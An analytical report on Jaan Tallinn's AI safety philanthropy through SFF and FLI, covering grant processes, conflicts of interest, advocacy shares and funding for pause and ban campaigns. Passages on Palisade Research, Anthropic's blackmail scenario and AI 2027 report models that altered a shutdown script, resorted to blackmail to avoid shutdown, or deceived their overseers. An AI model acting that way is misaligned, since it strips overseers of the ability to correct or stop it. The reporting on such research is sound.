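Much of Tallinn's giving doesn't go through open applications. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee, in which Tallinn talks with his advisers Critch and Eric Rogstad and with two to five anonymous voters who can approve or reject a grant. The committee approaches people and groups whose work might suit priorities that Tallinn and Critch wrote, and it doesn't take applications. People can email suggestions, but the address contains the word "unresponsive", which suggests they shouldn't expect a reply.

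The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists 28 grants for 2024, totalling $16.6 million, compared with $24.0 million for SFF's two rounds that year. About two-fifths of the money that SFF organised went to groups that hadn't competed for it. The largest grant was $4 million to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded. HITRECORD, which FLI later funded, got $1.2 million in two grants, and the foundation behind the messaging app Signal got $1 million.

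The committee's advantage is that it can act quickly on an idea nobody has applied to carry out, and applicants can't sway it with a well-written proposal. But it lacks the features that make the S-process interesting, since outsiders can't see who voted and there are no named recommenders to disown a grant. Someone who wants to know what Tallinn himself thinks is worth doing will probably learn more from this list than from the rounds.

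SFC has since added a prize to these methods, offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Companies would help check each other's security before releasing a model, with outsiders supervising. Tallinn guarantees $5 million and will add up to $5 million more, giving $1 for every $2 from other funders.

### The 2026 rounds

For 2026, SFF kept the three tracks in a Main Round and added three smaller themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. The last covers ways to improve human bodies and minds, partly so that people can keep pace with AI. SFF estimated funding of $14 million to $28 million for the Main Round and $2 million to $4 million for each themed round, or $20 million to $40 million in total.

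Recommenders who know the subject choose the winners of each themed round. SFF says the themes help it reach groups that wouldn't have done well before. This is a sensible correction, because a panel made up mainly of AI specialists would judge a farming charity poorly.

By mid-November 2026 SFF had published results for the Main Round, in which it expects to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice its highest estimate. Results for the themed rounds were due by the end of the month.

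Most of the growth came from Moskovitz. SFF lists each man's share of every grant, and these add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, including $9.0 million in Matching Pledges, and about $29.0 million from Moskovitz. The remaining half a million dollars or so is missing from the list. Tallinn contributed almost the same amount as in 2025, so the record total is not evidence that he is giving more.

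Tallinn and Moskovitz gave very different amounts to the same applicants. Moskovitz gave Lightcone Infrastructure $3.0 million, while Tallinn gave it $178,000 and made a Matching Pledge of $493,000. Tallinn gave Oath Technologies $2.7 million, and Moskovitz gave it $243,000. SFF lists no grants from Moskovitz alone but dozens from Tallinn alone, including $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI.

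A second donor affects applicants more than the total funding suggests, because a group that Tallinn likes only a little now has another donor who may trust its supporters on the panel.

### Is one enthusiast enough?

SFF says it designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. The usual argument is that the best ideas often look odd at first, and committees that need agreement tend to choose safe ones. MIRI is a fair example, because its view that developers must stop building advanced AI would divide almost any panel.

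The argument against giving the highest rating so much weight is statistical. Suppose twelve people estimate the worth of a mediocre project, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high. This method will therefore tend to fund the projects that somebody has overestimated most. For a training course, this wastes some money. It is worse for a project that could do harm, such as a campaign that discredits its own cause, because the other eleven people's doubts barely count.

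SFF has ways of limiting this. Recommenders talk to one another before settling their ratings, the synthetic recommender brings in the average view, and Tallinn can overrule the result. But the synthetic recommender directed only about a tenth of the money in 2025. SFF also hasn't published a comparison of how grants with one supporter and grants with many turned out, which would be the obvious test of the design after seven years.

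The results also depend on who the recommenders are. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had served as a recommender, wrote in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that most of the money in his round went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the first AI safety organisations came out of that movement. SFF changes its recommenders for each round, but it draws up the list of candidates with its funders. This gives Tallinn a say in who the recommenders are, though they are free to disagree with him.

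Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said SFF's managers had become too cautious and too opinionated about which grants they allow. He objected to a rule under which anything that remotely looked like advocating violence, even a joke by a fictional character, could lead to a permanent funding ban. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which relies on this money, so he isn't a neutral critic, though that reliance also gives him a reason not to criticize SFF.

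SFC asks a panel of outside organisations for opinions on proposed grants, then decides which grants to process and which to object to. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, early messages to recommenders and Speculators mistakenly described the panel as able to veto grants, when in fact its opinions aren't binding. SFC's own objections, however, give the administrators some influence over a process that is supposed to depend only on the ratings of the recommenders and the funder.

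### Recommenders with ties to applicants

Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of MIRI. MIRI applied in that round and received one of the largest recommendations.

They don't appear to have arranged it, since only 3% of MIRI's money came from the Main Track, and the other four members could have accounted for all of that. But they did take part in a round where recommenders from different tracks rated the same applications, and recommenders are supposed to influence each other through discussion. SFF may well have told them to stay out of any discussion of MIRI, but its announcement of the results, which names them and lists MIRI's grant, gives no rule on conflicts of interest.

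Mowshowitz, one of the three Freedom Track recommenders, had received an unconditional $200,000 gift from Tallinn through the Initiative Committee the year before. He therefore had a financial reason to stay on good terms with the funder whose money he was directing, though the gift isn't a tie to an applicant and Tallinn is entitled to consult someone he admires.

The people who run SFF have ties too. Critch is the volunteer president of BERI, the charity that funded SFF's start. In 2026 the two funders granted $549,000 to BERI itself, and several other projects receive their money through BERI, their fiscal sponsor. Critch wasn't among the named recommenders in 2025, but he advises SFF and sits on the Initiative Committee.

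In a field this small, a rule against all ties between recommenders and the groups they fund would exclude most of the people who know the work. Disclosure is the practical alternative, and SFF's record on it is mixed. It publishes how much each track contributed to each grant, so anyone can see that the Main Track gave MIRI so little. But it let three of the twelve recommenders stay anonymous, including one of the three on the Freedom Track, so outsiders can't check whether that person had ties to the groups that shared the track's $13.99 million. SFF already puts an asterisk beside a grant that a recommender has disowned, and it could mark recusals the same way without naming anyone.

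## What kinds of work does Tallinn's money support?

Most of Tallinn's money pays for research. SFF's 2025 round is the best one to examine because Tallinn was its only donor. Groups that try to change public opinion or policy on AI received 13% to 29% of that round's money, depending on which groups one counts. The most reasonable estimate is about a quarter.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't sort its grants by type of work, and it lists the purpose of nearly every one as "general support", which lets a group spend the money on anything it does. Any breakdown by type of work therefore has to classify the groups themselves.

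### Two ways to count advocacy

The table below puts each of the 88 recommendations, which total $34.33 million, in one category. The narrow count classifies groups by their main work, so a research institute counts as research even if it hopes to influence Congress. The broad count treats four more groups as advocates because they do much of their work for the public or for politicians.

| Type of work | Narrow count | Broad count |
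|---|---|---|
| Technical research and training for researchers | $10.63 million (31%) | $7.89 million (23%) |
| Policy, legal and strategy research | $8.65 million (25%) | $8.65 million (25%) |
| Lobbying, campaigning and public information | $4.37 million (13%) | $9.93 million (29%) |
| Journalism and forecasting | $3.74 million (11%) | $0.92 million (3%) |
| Biosecurity | $2.31 million (7%) | $2.31 million (7%) |
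| Other or unclear | $4.63 million (13%) | $4.63 million (13%) |

The narrow count includes six advocacy groups:

- AI Policy Institute, $1,635,000
- Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $772,000
- Civic AI Security Program, $600,000
- Encode, $516,000
- Center for Humane Technology, $468,000
- Secure AI Project, $383,000

The broad count adds the AI Futures Project ($2,035,000), MIRI ($1,607,000), Palisade Research ($1,133,000) and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000). Counting these four as advocacy makes it the largest category instead of the fourth-largest. Four of the six biggest recommendations in the round went to groups in the broad count.

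If advocacy means work intended to change opinion or policy on severe risks from AI, the broad count is more accurate. Tarbell fits this definition least well because it supports journalism, and excluding it gives 27%. Some of Palisade's work is ordinary research, and excluding that as well lowers the share to about a quarter.

Policy research is also hard to separate from lobbying. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington, argues for particular policies, and the name of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology suggests that it does advocacy. Including both would raise the narrow share to 15%. About $1.4 million went to projects that are hard to classify, such as Medronho and Missing Measures. Even if all of them were campaigns, the narrow share would be only 17%.

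The estimate that 86% of the round was for AI is based on sorting groups by subject rather than by kind of work, so an AI laboratory and an AI lobby group both count towards it. It is the midpoint between 82%, which counts only groups that clearly work mainly on AI, and 89%, which adds groups that do some work on it. Biosecurity comes to about 7% by that method as well.

Tallinn's own priorities don't separate research from advocacy either. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who served as a Main Track recommender in 2026, describes them in a call for applications, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). Shapira divides the work on extinction risk into "restrictive" and "constructive" efforts. Restrictive efforts include liability laws, speed limits on training and global off switches. Constructive efforts try to make powerful AI safer in case it arrives anyway,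 for instance through chips that can shut themselves down. Both kinds of work need engineers and people who can get laws passed.

The recommenders disagreed about how much advocacy to fund. On the broad count, the ten groups received 32% of the Freedom Track's money and 28% of the Main Track's, but only 4% of the Fairness Track's. Fairness Track recommenders preferred university research and policy institutes. If Tallinn had given that panel more weight, the advocacy share would have been much smaller.

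### The AI Policy Institute

The AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson founded in 2023, mainly commissions opinion polls. It hires a polling firm to ask American voters about AI companies or a particular bill, then takes the answers to reporters and legislators. In its first survey, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Such results help the whole movement, because any campaigner can tell a senator that voters already agree. But the institute, like FLI, chooses its own questions, and the answers are weak evidence of how much people care. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reproduces figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor, in which 64% of voters thought AI could plausibly threaten humanity's survival. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, even after a week in which voters' interest in it had surged.

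SFF recommended more for the institute, a polling organisation, than for any other group except the AI Futures Project. That single grant accounts for 37% of the narrow advocacy total, and without it the narrow share would fall to 8%.

The institute's money goes through the Hack Foundation, a charity best known for its clubs for teenage programmers that also acts as a fiscal sponsor, so someone searching tax filings for AI lobbying could easily miss it. The panel seems to have thought the grant was about the right size. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how it would spend another $15 million, the institute would have received less than $100,000 of it.

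### The other campaigners

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the charity that organised the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Of the campaign groups, the Action Fund had the most room for more money. It would have received $840,000 of the simulated $15 million, more than the amount actually recommended for it.

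A photo caption in Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) describes Tallinn as a board member of this group's parent, the Center for AI Safety. The charity itself received a Speculation Grant of $433,911, more than the $289,000 the panel eventually recommended for it. Outsiders can't tell how much the board seat influenced either sum.

The Secure AI Project works on state legislation and co-sponsored SB 53, the weaker law on AI transparency that California adopted in 2025. The Civic AI Security Program builds demonstrations that show officials what AI can do, such as imitating a real person. The Center for Humane Technology became known for criticising social media and now also campaigns on AI. Much of its work concerns chatbots and children, so counting its whole grant as advocacy on catastrophic risk probably overstates that funding.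 Encode lobbies for AI laws.

### The AI Futures Project

The largest recommendation in the round went to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo started after he left OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how the next few years might go, in which an AI company uses its own systems to speed up its research and the systems learn to deceive the people checking them. In one ending the companies keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone, while in the other the leading company slows down and keeps control. The group presented the story as a forecast rather than a plea, and supported it with long technical appendices. But a vivid story reaches people who would never read an appendix, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read *AI 2027*. Critics objected that the mathematical model behind its dates was weak, and the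 group has since revised its forecasts. Because a forecast can change how politicians think about the problem even if it gets the year wrong, there is good reason to count the group as an advocate and to check its work closely.

Main Track recommenders directed three-quarters of the group's money, and $500,000 of the $2,035,000 was a Matching Pledge.

### Palisade Research, Tarbell and MIRI

Palisade Research runs experiments to show people what AI systems might do. In a 2025 experiment, it gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes altered the script so it could keep working. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

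The result got a lot of press, but it can be explained without a will to survive. Developers train these models to finish tasks, and the instructions gave them two conflicting things to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the behaviour stopped when the instructions stated plainly that the shutdown took priority. Still, the experiment showed that a model can override an instruction its user cares about, which is worrying.

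Palisade has also released interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about whether they expect a catastrophe. Most of the speakers are former employees, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to company cultures that discourage current staff from speaking. He may be right, but people who leave are also likely to be more worried than those who stay, so the interviews are poor evidence of what a typical employee believes.

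The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays for reporting on AI. It had unusually wide support on the panel, with all three tracks giving it something. The simulated average recommender contributed $402,000, about half the total. Tarbell's donors can expect more coverage of AI companies, but not to choose the stories, because the newsrooms edit them. Good reporting may also embarrass other groups those donors fund.

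The narrow count lists MIRI under technical research only because of its history. Its staff spent many years on the mathematics of controlling advanced AI, but now put most of their effort into warning people about it. Greg Casar, the congressman working with Bernie Sanders on a ban, came to believe in the danger through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, according to Mowshowitz. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but he said about six members of Congress came through the room at a recent meeting planned with one.

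### Research and everything else

Excluding MIRI and Palisade, the technical research money is spread thinly across 28 recommendations averaging $282,000. The largest was $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which brings ideas from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety, and the second largest went to FAR AI. Others went to individual researchers, such as John Wentworth, or to programmes that train newcomers.

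METR, which got $548,000, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Campaigners often quote its results, so some of this research reaches politicians too. In the simulation, METR would have received $1.21 million of the next $15 million, more than any other group.

Money for policy research went to larger institutions. RAND, which has advised the American government since the 1940s, received $1,022,000 for its centre on technology and security. The Centre for the Governance of AI received $756,000 and the Oxford China Policy Lab $719,000. These groups write for officials, and a few of them probably influence legislation more than any of the campaigners. Unlike campaigners, research institutes are supposed to publish what they find, even when it is inconvenient for their donors.

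Almost all of the biosecurity money goes to two related projects. SecureDNA, which got $1.5 million, makes software that checks orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't send someone the parts of a dangerous virus. SecureBio, the charity that receives SecureDNA's money, got $754,000 for its own work.

The "other" row has the oddest mixture. It includes $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and a conference site in Berkeley where many AI safety people meet. It also includes Ovelle Bio, which is trying to make human eggs from stem cells, and the Vitalism Charity Project, which wants to end death from ageing. These last two have little to do with AI, but they fit a fund named for flourishing as well as survival.

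### How much of this was money?

SFF's list shows recommendations, and most of the money hadn't been paid out when SFF published it. Only $6.15 million, or 18%, had gone out as Speculation Grants. Another $18.42 million depended on SFF and the recipients completing the paperwork, and about $9.7 million depended on the recipients raising money elsewhere.

These conditions affected some advocacy groups more than others. None of the six groups in the narrow count had a Matching Pledge. The four extra groups in the broad count had $3.02 million in Matching Pledges, more than half of what SFF recommended for them. Palisade's $1,133,000 was made up of a $928,000 pledge and a $205,000 Speculation Grant, so if it had raised nothing from others, it would have received less than a fifth of the total.

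If no one had met any of the matching conditions, the narrow advocacy share would have been about 17% instead of the original 13%, and the broad share about 27% instead of 29%. The real figures probably lie in between, so the choice of which groups to count affects the shares more than the uncertainty about payment does.

The Secure AI Project got more than the $383,000 recommended for it, because it had already received a Speculation Grant of $520,000.

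The round also leaves out the grants Tallinn makes through the Initiative Committee, so public persuasion could make up a larger or smaller share of his total giving.

### Has the advocacy share grown?

It has almost certainly grown since SFF began. Of the six groups in the narrow count, only the Center for Humane Technology existed when SFF made its first grants in 2019. SFF could have funded other campaigners then, but its first round totaled $2.01 million, less than the AI Futures Project alone was offered in 2025.

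Growth since 2024 is much less clear. That year SFF recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, or 8% of the $19.4 million in its main round. The narrow advocacy share was therefore at least 8% in 2024, and it can't have risen by more than about four percentage points by 2025. The share may have fallen if other campaigners also received large recommendations in 2024. The Action Fund's recommendation dropped by more than half from 2024 to 2025.

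Some groups close to the boundary have grown quickly. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists a $189,000 SFF grant to the Foundation for American Innovation in July 2023. SFF's 2025 recommendation for the foundation was four times as large. The share of SFF's money going to work on AI has also risen, from about 77% in 2024, though that figure comes from a rougher count.

The 2026 Main Round was nearly twice the size of the 2025 round, so the dollar amounts are hard to compare. Tallinn gave the AI Futures Project $1.3 million, well below his 2025 commitment, although he gave about the same amount overall. One group isn't enough to establish a trend. Sorting the 2026 grants by the same rule, with Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money counted separately, would show whether the share rose and which donor was responsible.

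Nobody sets a target for advocacy's share of these rounds, which depends on the recommenders' ratings and the weight Tallinn gives each recommender. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 panel had over 200 applications and that each recommender was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round. That is less than nine minutes per application, including meetings. He spends far more time than that and still feels rushed. The time pressure gives an advantage to groups whose work the recommenders already know, and recommenders are more likely to have heard of people who campaign in public than people who write technical papers.

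SFF's lists will also cover less of Tallinn's giving from now on. He is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Oliver Habryka announced this platform in 2026, and it uses the S-process. Its organisers plan four rounds a year and expected to recommend about $20 million in the first by late October 2026. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. This should give each applicant a more careful reading, but it will make the mix of grants depend even more on which specialists join.

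## How much reaches the groups that campaign for a pause or a ban?

Very little of the money reached these groups before 2026. That year SFF recommended its first grant to PauseAI, the best-known protest group, and FLI announced $200,000 for PauseAI US, a separate organisation. FLI's grant and Tallinn's part of the SFF money come to $1,255,000, including a small sum for PauseAI's German branch. ControlAI has a much bigger budget than PauseAI and has reportedly received money directly from Tallinn, but the amount isn't public. Neither funder is known to have given a grant to StopAI, which blockades company offices. Encode has received money from both but doesn't campaign for a pause.

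| Group | What it wants | From FLI | From Tallinn through SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause the most powerful AI | None known | $1,017,000 recommended in 2026, plus $38,000 for its German branch |
| PauseAI US | A pause, with a focus on Washington | $200,000 recommended in 2026 | None |
| StopAI | A permanent ban on AGI | None known | None |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | None known | None |
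| Encode | Safety laws | $250,000 approved in 2024 | $566,000 recommended in 2024 and 2025 |

The SFF column is more reliable than the FLI column because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations for every year these groups have existed. FLI's tax returns don't name foreign recipients, and PauseAI and ControlAI are both based in Europe.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023, soon after FLI's pause letter. PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI until developers know how to make it safe. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, it has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024, and donations to it are tax-deductible.

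The protests PauseAI is known for are a small part of what its volunteers do. In an undated tally, PauseAI counted more than 15 protests in seven countries and more than 100 other events, such as flyering sessions and workshops on lobbying. It had over 1,000 members at the time. Its national chapters also write to legislators. A volunteer in one small chapter, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, described how the chapter shared sample emails and sent an experienced member to a newcomer's first meeting with a politician. The volunteer said the chapter was still working out how to track which of its actions had any effect.

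PauseAI ran on small sums until 2026. It asked donors for €21,000 to pay stipends to at least ten volunteers in 2026, or about €2,100 each before matching gifts. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, reported raising around £13,000 from individuals in two months. An earlier PauseAI plan for how it would spend €200,000 included a social media director as one of the main items.

PauseAI was short of money in 2026. In June its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, published *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a long appeal for funders to take protest movements seriously. It argues that laws on AI are much more likely to succeed with an organised public behind them. Asked about finances in an online discussion, Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said he was confident of finding enough "in time to continue operating". He added that PauseAI had just heard about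 a significant donation, but he didn't name the donor.

SFF's 2026 round should make PauseAI larger. Tallinn's $1,017,000 and Moskovitz's $480,000 total $1,497,000, more than six times the €200,000 in the old plan. The money is for general support, and none of it is a Matching Pledge.

PauseAI's income from other donors in 2026 isn't clear, so any figure for SFF's share is an estimate. If other donors gave €200,000 in a year, SFF's two donors would supply about 87% of PauseAI's income, and Tallinn alone about 59%. If PauseAI spread the SFF money over two years, they would still supply about three-quarters. Dutch charities with PauseAI's tax status have to publish their accounts, so the actual share should become public.

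It is also unclear why SFF's panel chose PauseAI in 2026 but not in earlier rounds, or whether PauseAI had applied before. The S-process lets one enthusiastic recommender direct a lot of money, and the whole explanation may be that Liron Shapira, who has publicly supported PauseAI, sat on the 2026 panel. But Moskovitz sets his own weights for the recommenders and still gave a substantial sum, so he must have put some trust in whoever backed PauseAI.

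### PauseAI US

PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, has its own leaders and approach, and da Rui and Fournes said their appeal wasn't about it. On its donation page, the group says it builds local groups that show public demand for slowing AI down, lobbies through meetings with legislators and through its volunteers, and pursues legal strategies.

Elmore began as a lone organiser. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she wrote that she could quit her job because individual donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each. She had no charity yet, so these were donors who didn't need a tax deduction. She also received a grant from Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside SFF's 2023 round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and that round, so some of his money probably helped to start PauseAI US, though the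 amount would have been small by his standards.

Tax returns show almost nothing else before 2026. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists a single grant, $100,000 in 2024 from Manifold for Charity, to fund the group until mid-2025. Manifold for Charity runs Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, so the money originally came from someone else. SFF recommended $90,000 of Tallinn's money for Manifund that year, but as general support for the platform, and there is no sign that it went to PauseAI US.

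FLI's grant is the first from either funder to PauseAI US itself. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) recommends $200,000 to raise public awareness and build "community engagement for responsible AI development". The intended message is "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." The summary doesn't mention protests or lobbying, or use the word "pause" except in the group's name. That wording makes sense for a charity like FLI, because a grant for public education doesn't count towards its lobbying limit. The grant still frees PauseAI US to spend other donors' money on lobbying.

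The grant is twice the size of the only other one in the tax records, so it is probably important to PauseAI US. Its tax return for 2026, due next year, will show what share of its income came from FLI.

This is a small commitment for the Future of Life Institute. Two months later, FLI recommended $1,950,000, almost ten times as much, for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which supports research and tries to influence policy (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026).

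### StopAI

StopAI wants a permanent ban on AGI and is willing to break the law to get one. Its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. One of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in 2025. PauseAI, by contrast, tells its protesters to stay within the law.

Neither SFF nor FLI has published a grant to StopAI. StopAI asks the public for donations, and there is no public account of who gives.

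Tallinn has also funded research on a related idea. SFF recommended $170,000 in 2022 for a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs and $135,000 in 2024 for one called AGI Inherent Non-Safety. Judging by their titles, both projects concern whether AGI can ever be made safe. Showing that it can't would strengthen StopAI's case for a permanent ban, which depends on that claim. But funding this research is very different from funding blockades, and SFF also funds dozens of researchers who assume the problem can be solved.

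### ControlAI

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, relies much less on volunteers than PauseAI does. Its staff brief politicians in person, and it uses paid publicity to ask viewers to contact their representatives. Fournes said ControlAI's budget was about ten times PauseAI's, which would be a few million dollars a year if PauseAI was spending a few hundred thousand at the time.

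The Guardian named Tallinn among ControlAI's backers in December 2025, without giving an amount. This is probably right, but his support could be anything from a token gift to most of the budget. SFF's lists don't include ControlAI in any round, and no FLI grant to it is known. But SFF's lists don't cover everything Tallinn gives. He reported $51 million in grants for 2024, while his part of that year's SFF rounds and Initiative Committee grants comes to about $39.2 million. Some of the difference is probably timing, but some could be gifts that appear on neither list. British nonprofits don't have to name their donors, so only Tallinn or ControlAI could confirm whether he gave and how much.

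The Guardian reported in the same article that more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. This is the best evidence that any of the five groups has had a measurable effect on legislators, because the politicians put their names to a position and ControlAI had approached many of them directly. But a signature commits a backbencher to very little, and some of them may have agreed with ControlAI before it contacted them.

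### Paying people who make videos

ControlAI also pays popular video makers to talk about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story from April 2026, reports that one paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million views in 2025. An episode of SciShow, a science channel co-founded by the author Hank Green, drew 1.8 million with ControlAI as its sponsor. Together, the two videos drew more than 400 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel, which drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026 combined.

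The comparison is a good argument against running one's own channel, but a poor measure of persuasion. SciShow's millions of subscribers would have watched some other episode that day, so the view count mostly reflects an audience that Green and his colleagues had already built. It doesn't measure how many viewers stayed for the part on AI, believed it or did anything about it. ControlAI could get closer to an answer by giving each video its own link and counting the messages that viewers send to legislators. Without the price of each video, we also can't tell whether this is cheaper than, for example, hiring another person to brief politicians.

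The people ControlAI pays don't necessarily agree with it. Green told the Washington Post that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other side seriously. He has also interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without sponsorship. A sceptical presenter may be more credible to viewers than a campaigner, but he has no reason to raise the subject again once the payment ends.

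Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, thinks the main problem is that most people haven't heard the argument. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found some support for this. In its research, the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. (Tallinn gave Seismic $7,000 through SFF in 2026.) But people may rank the danger last because they have heard of it and don't believe it, in which case more videos would help less. Fournes thinks a different survey, by the French Center for AI Safety, shows that many people already agree and now need to be organised. PauseAI's and ControlAI's budgets follow from these two views.

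Other groups also fund video makers and other online creators. FLI's Digital Media Accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend as much in two months as FLI recommended for PauseAI US. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of what they posted was about AI's effects on society, but it did not require them to take a particular view. Janet Oganah, who posts as JatGPT on TikTok, mostly covers AI and work.

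Alarming claims attract more viewers to online videos, which is a problem for groups that want people to trust them. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but it came from an artificial scenario that researchers had built to see how badly a model might behave. Someone who saw only the title would have thought something much worse had happened.

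### Encode

Encode is the group that least belongs on this list. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020, under the name Encode Justice, and it works for particular laws. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, the transparency law that passed, neither of which would have paused AI development.

FLI approved $250,000 for Encode in 2024. SFF recommended $50,000 the same year, through a fiscal sponsor called the March On Foundation, and $516,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure includes a $234,000 Speculation Grant that Encode already had. According to SFF, $504,000 of the 2025 recommendation came from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track, so three people were responsible for nearly all of it. Encode isn't in the published results for 2026.

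The $816,000 from the two funders was clearly important to an organisation as small as Encode, but calculating its share of the budget would require Encode's tax returns for both years. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about the group's funding. Encode says Musk has never paid for its work.

### Do these donors pay for the street protests?

Before 2026, the only known contribution from Tallinn or FLI to any of the three protest groups was Tallinn's part of Elmore's Lightspeed grant. SFF's 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in grants and nothing for any of them. PauseAI had been demonstrating for three years by 2026, mostly on donations from individuals. Critics sometimes say that a few rich men bankroll the protests against AI, but for those years this is close to false.

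The claim is now partly true of PauseAI, which can expect to get most of its money from Tallinn and Moskovitz for a year or two. FLI also supports PauseAI US. The claim remains unsupported for StopAI, whose blockades attract the most hostile coverage.

Demonstrations don't cost much. PauseAI lists people first among the things it spends donations on, followed by events, software, campaign materials and legal costs. If it keeps to that order, the SFF money will mostly pay for salaries and stipends. More organisers should eventually lead to more protests, but donors can't easily increase the number of people who attend.

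The 2026 results also put PauseAI's grant in proportion. The amounts below include Matching Pledges.

| Recipient | Work | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Measuring what AI can do | $2,201,000 | None |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasting | $1,305,000 | None |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British policy research | $1,079,000 | $3,000 |
| PauseAI | Campaigning | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
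| Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy research | $826,000 | None |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | $10,000 | $465,000 |

PauseAI was new to the list, but it received the fourth-largest sum that Tallinn gave without matching conditions, and more than he gave several established research institutes. Still, he and Moskovitz put only about 2% of the $63.64 million round into PauseAI and its German branch. Tallinn gave them about 3% of his own contribution.

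The share looks much the same in 2025 if MIRI counts as a campaign for a ban, which is fair given what its leaders now say. MIRI's recommendation was 4.7% of that round. In the 2026 round, MIRI is listed only as the fiscal sponsor of two other projects. Pause and ban campaigns therefore got between 3% and 5% of Tallinn's money in both rounds, and the main change was which group received it.

PauseAI, a protest group, joined SFF's portfolio as most of the lobby groups left it, so its arrival wasn't part of a general move towards campaigning either. SFF recommended money for six clear advocacy groups in 2025, and only one of them, the Civic AI Security Program, appears in the 2026 list. The lobbyists and pollsters may have found larger donors elsewhere, or may not have applied.

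### Why large donors have been wary of protesters

The law is part of the reason. An American charity can't exist to encourage people to break it. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service refused tax exemption to a peace group because it urged demonstrators to violate local ordinances. StopAI's blockades would raise the same problem, so funding it would be a real risk for FLI. Elmore's protests are legal, but she says political groups like hers are shut out of many common sources of charitable money.

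Tallinn has more legal freedom than FLI. He can give his own money to individuals, as he did when he gave Mowshowitz $200,000, and he can fund groups without charitable status if he gives up the tax benefit. The law therefore explains less about his choices than about FLI's.

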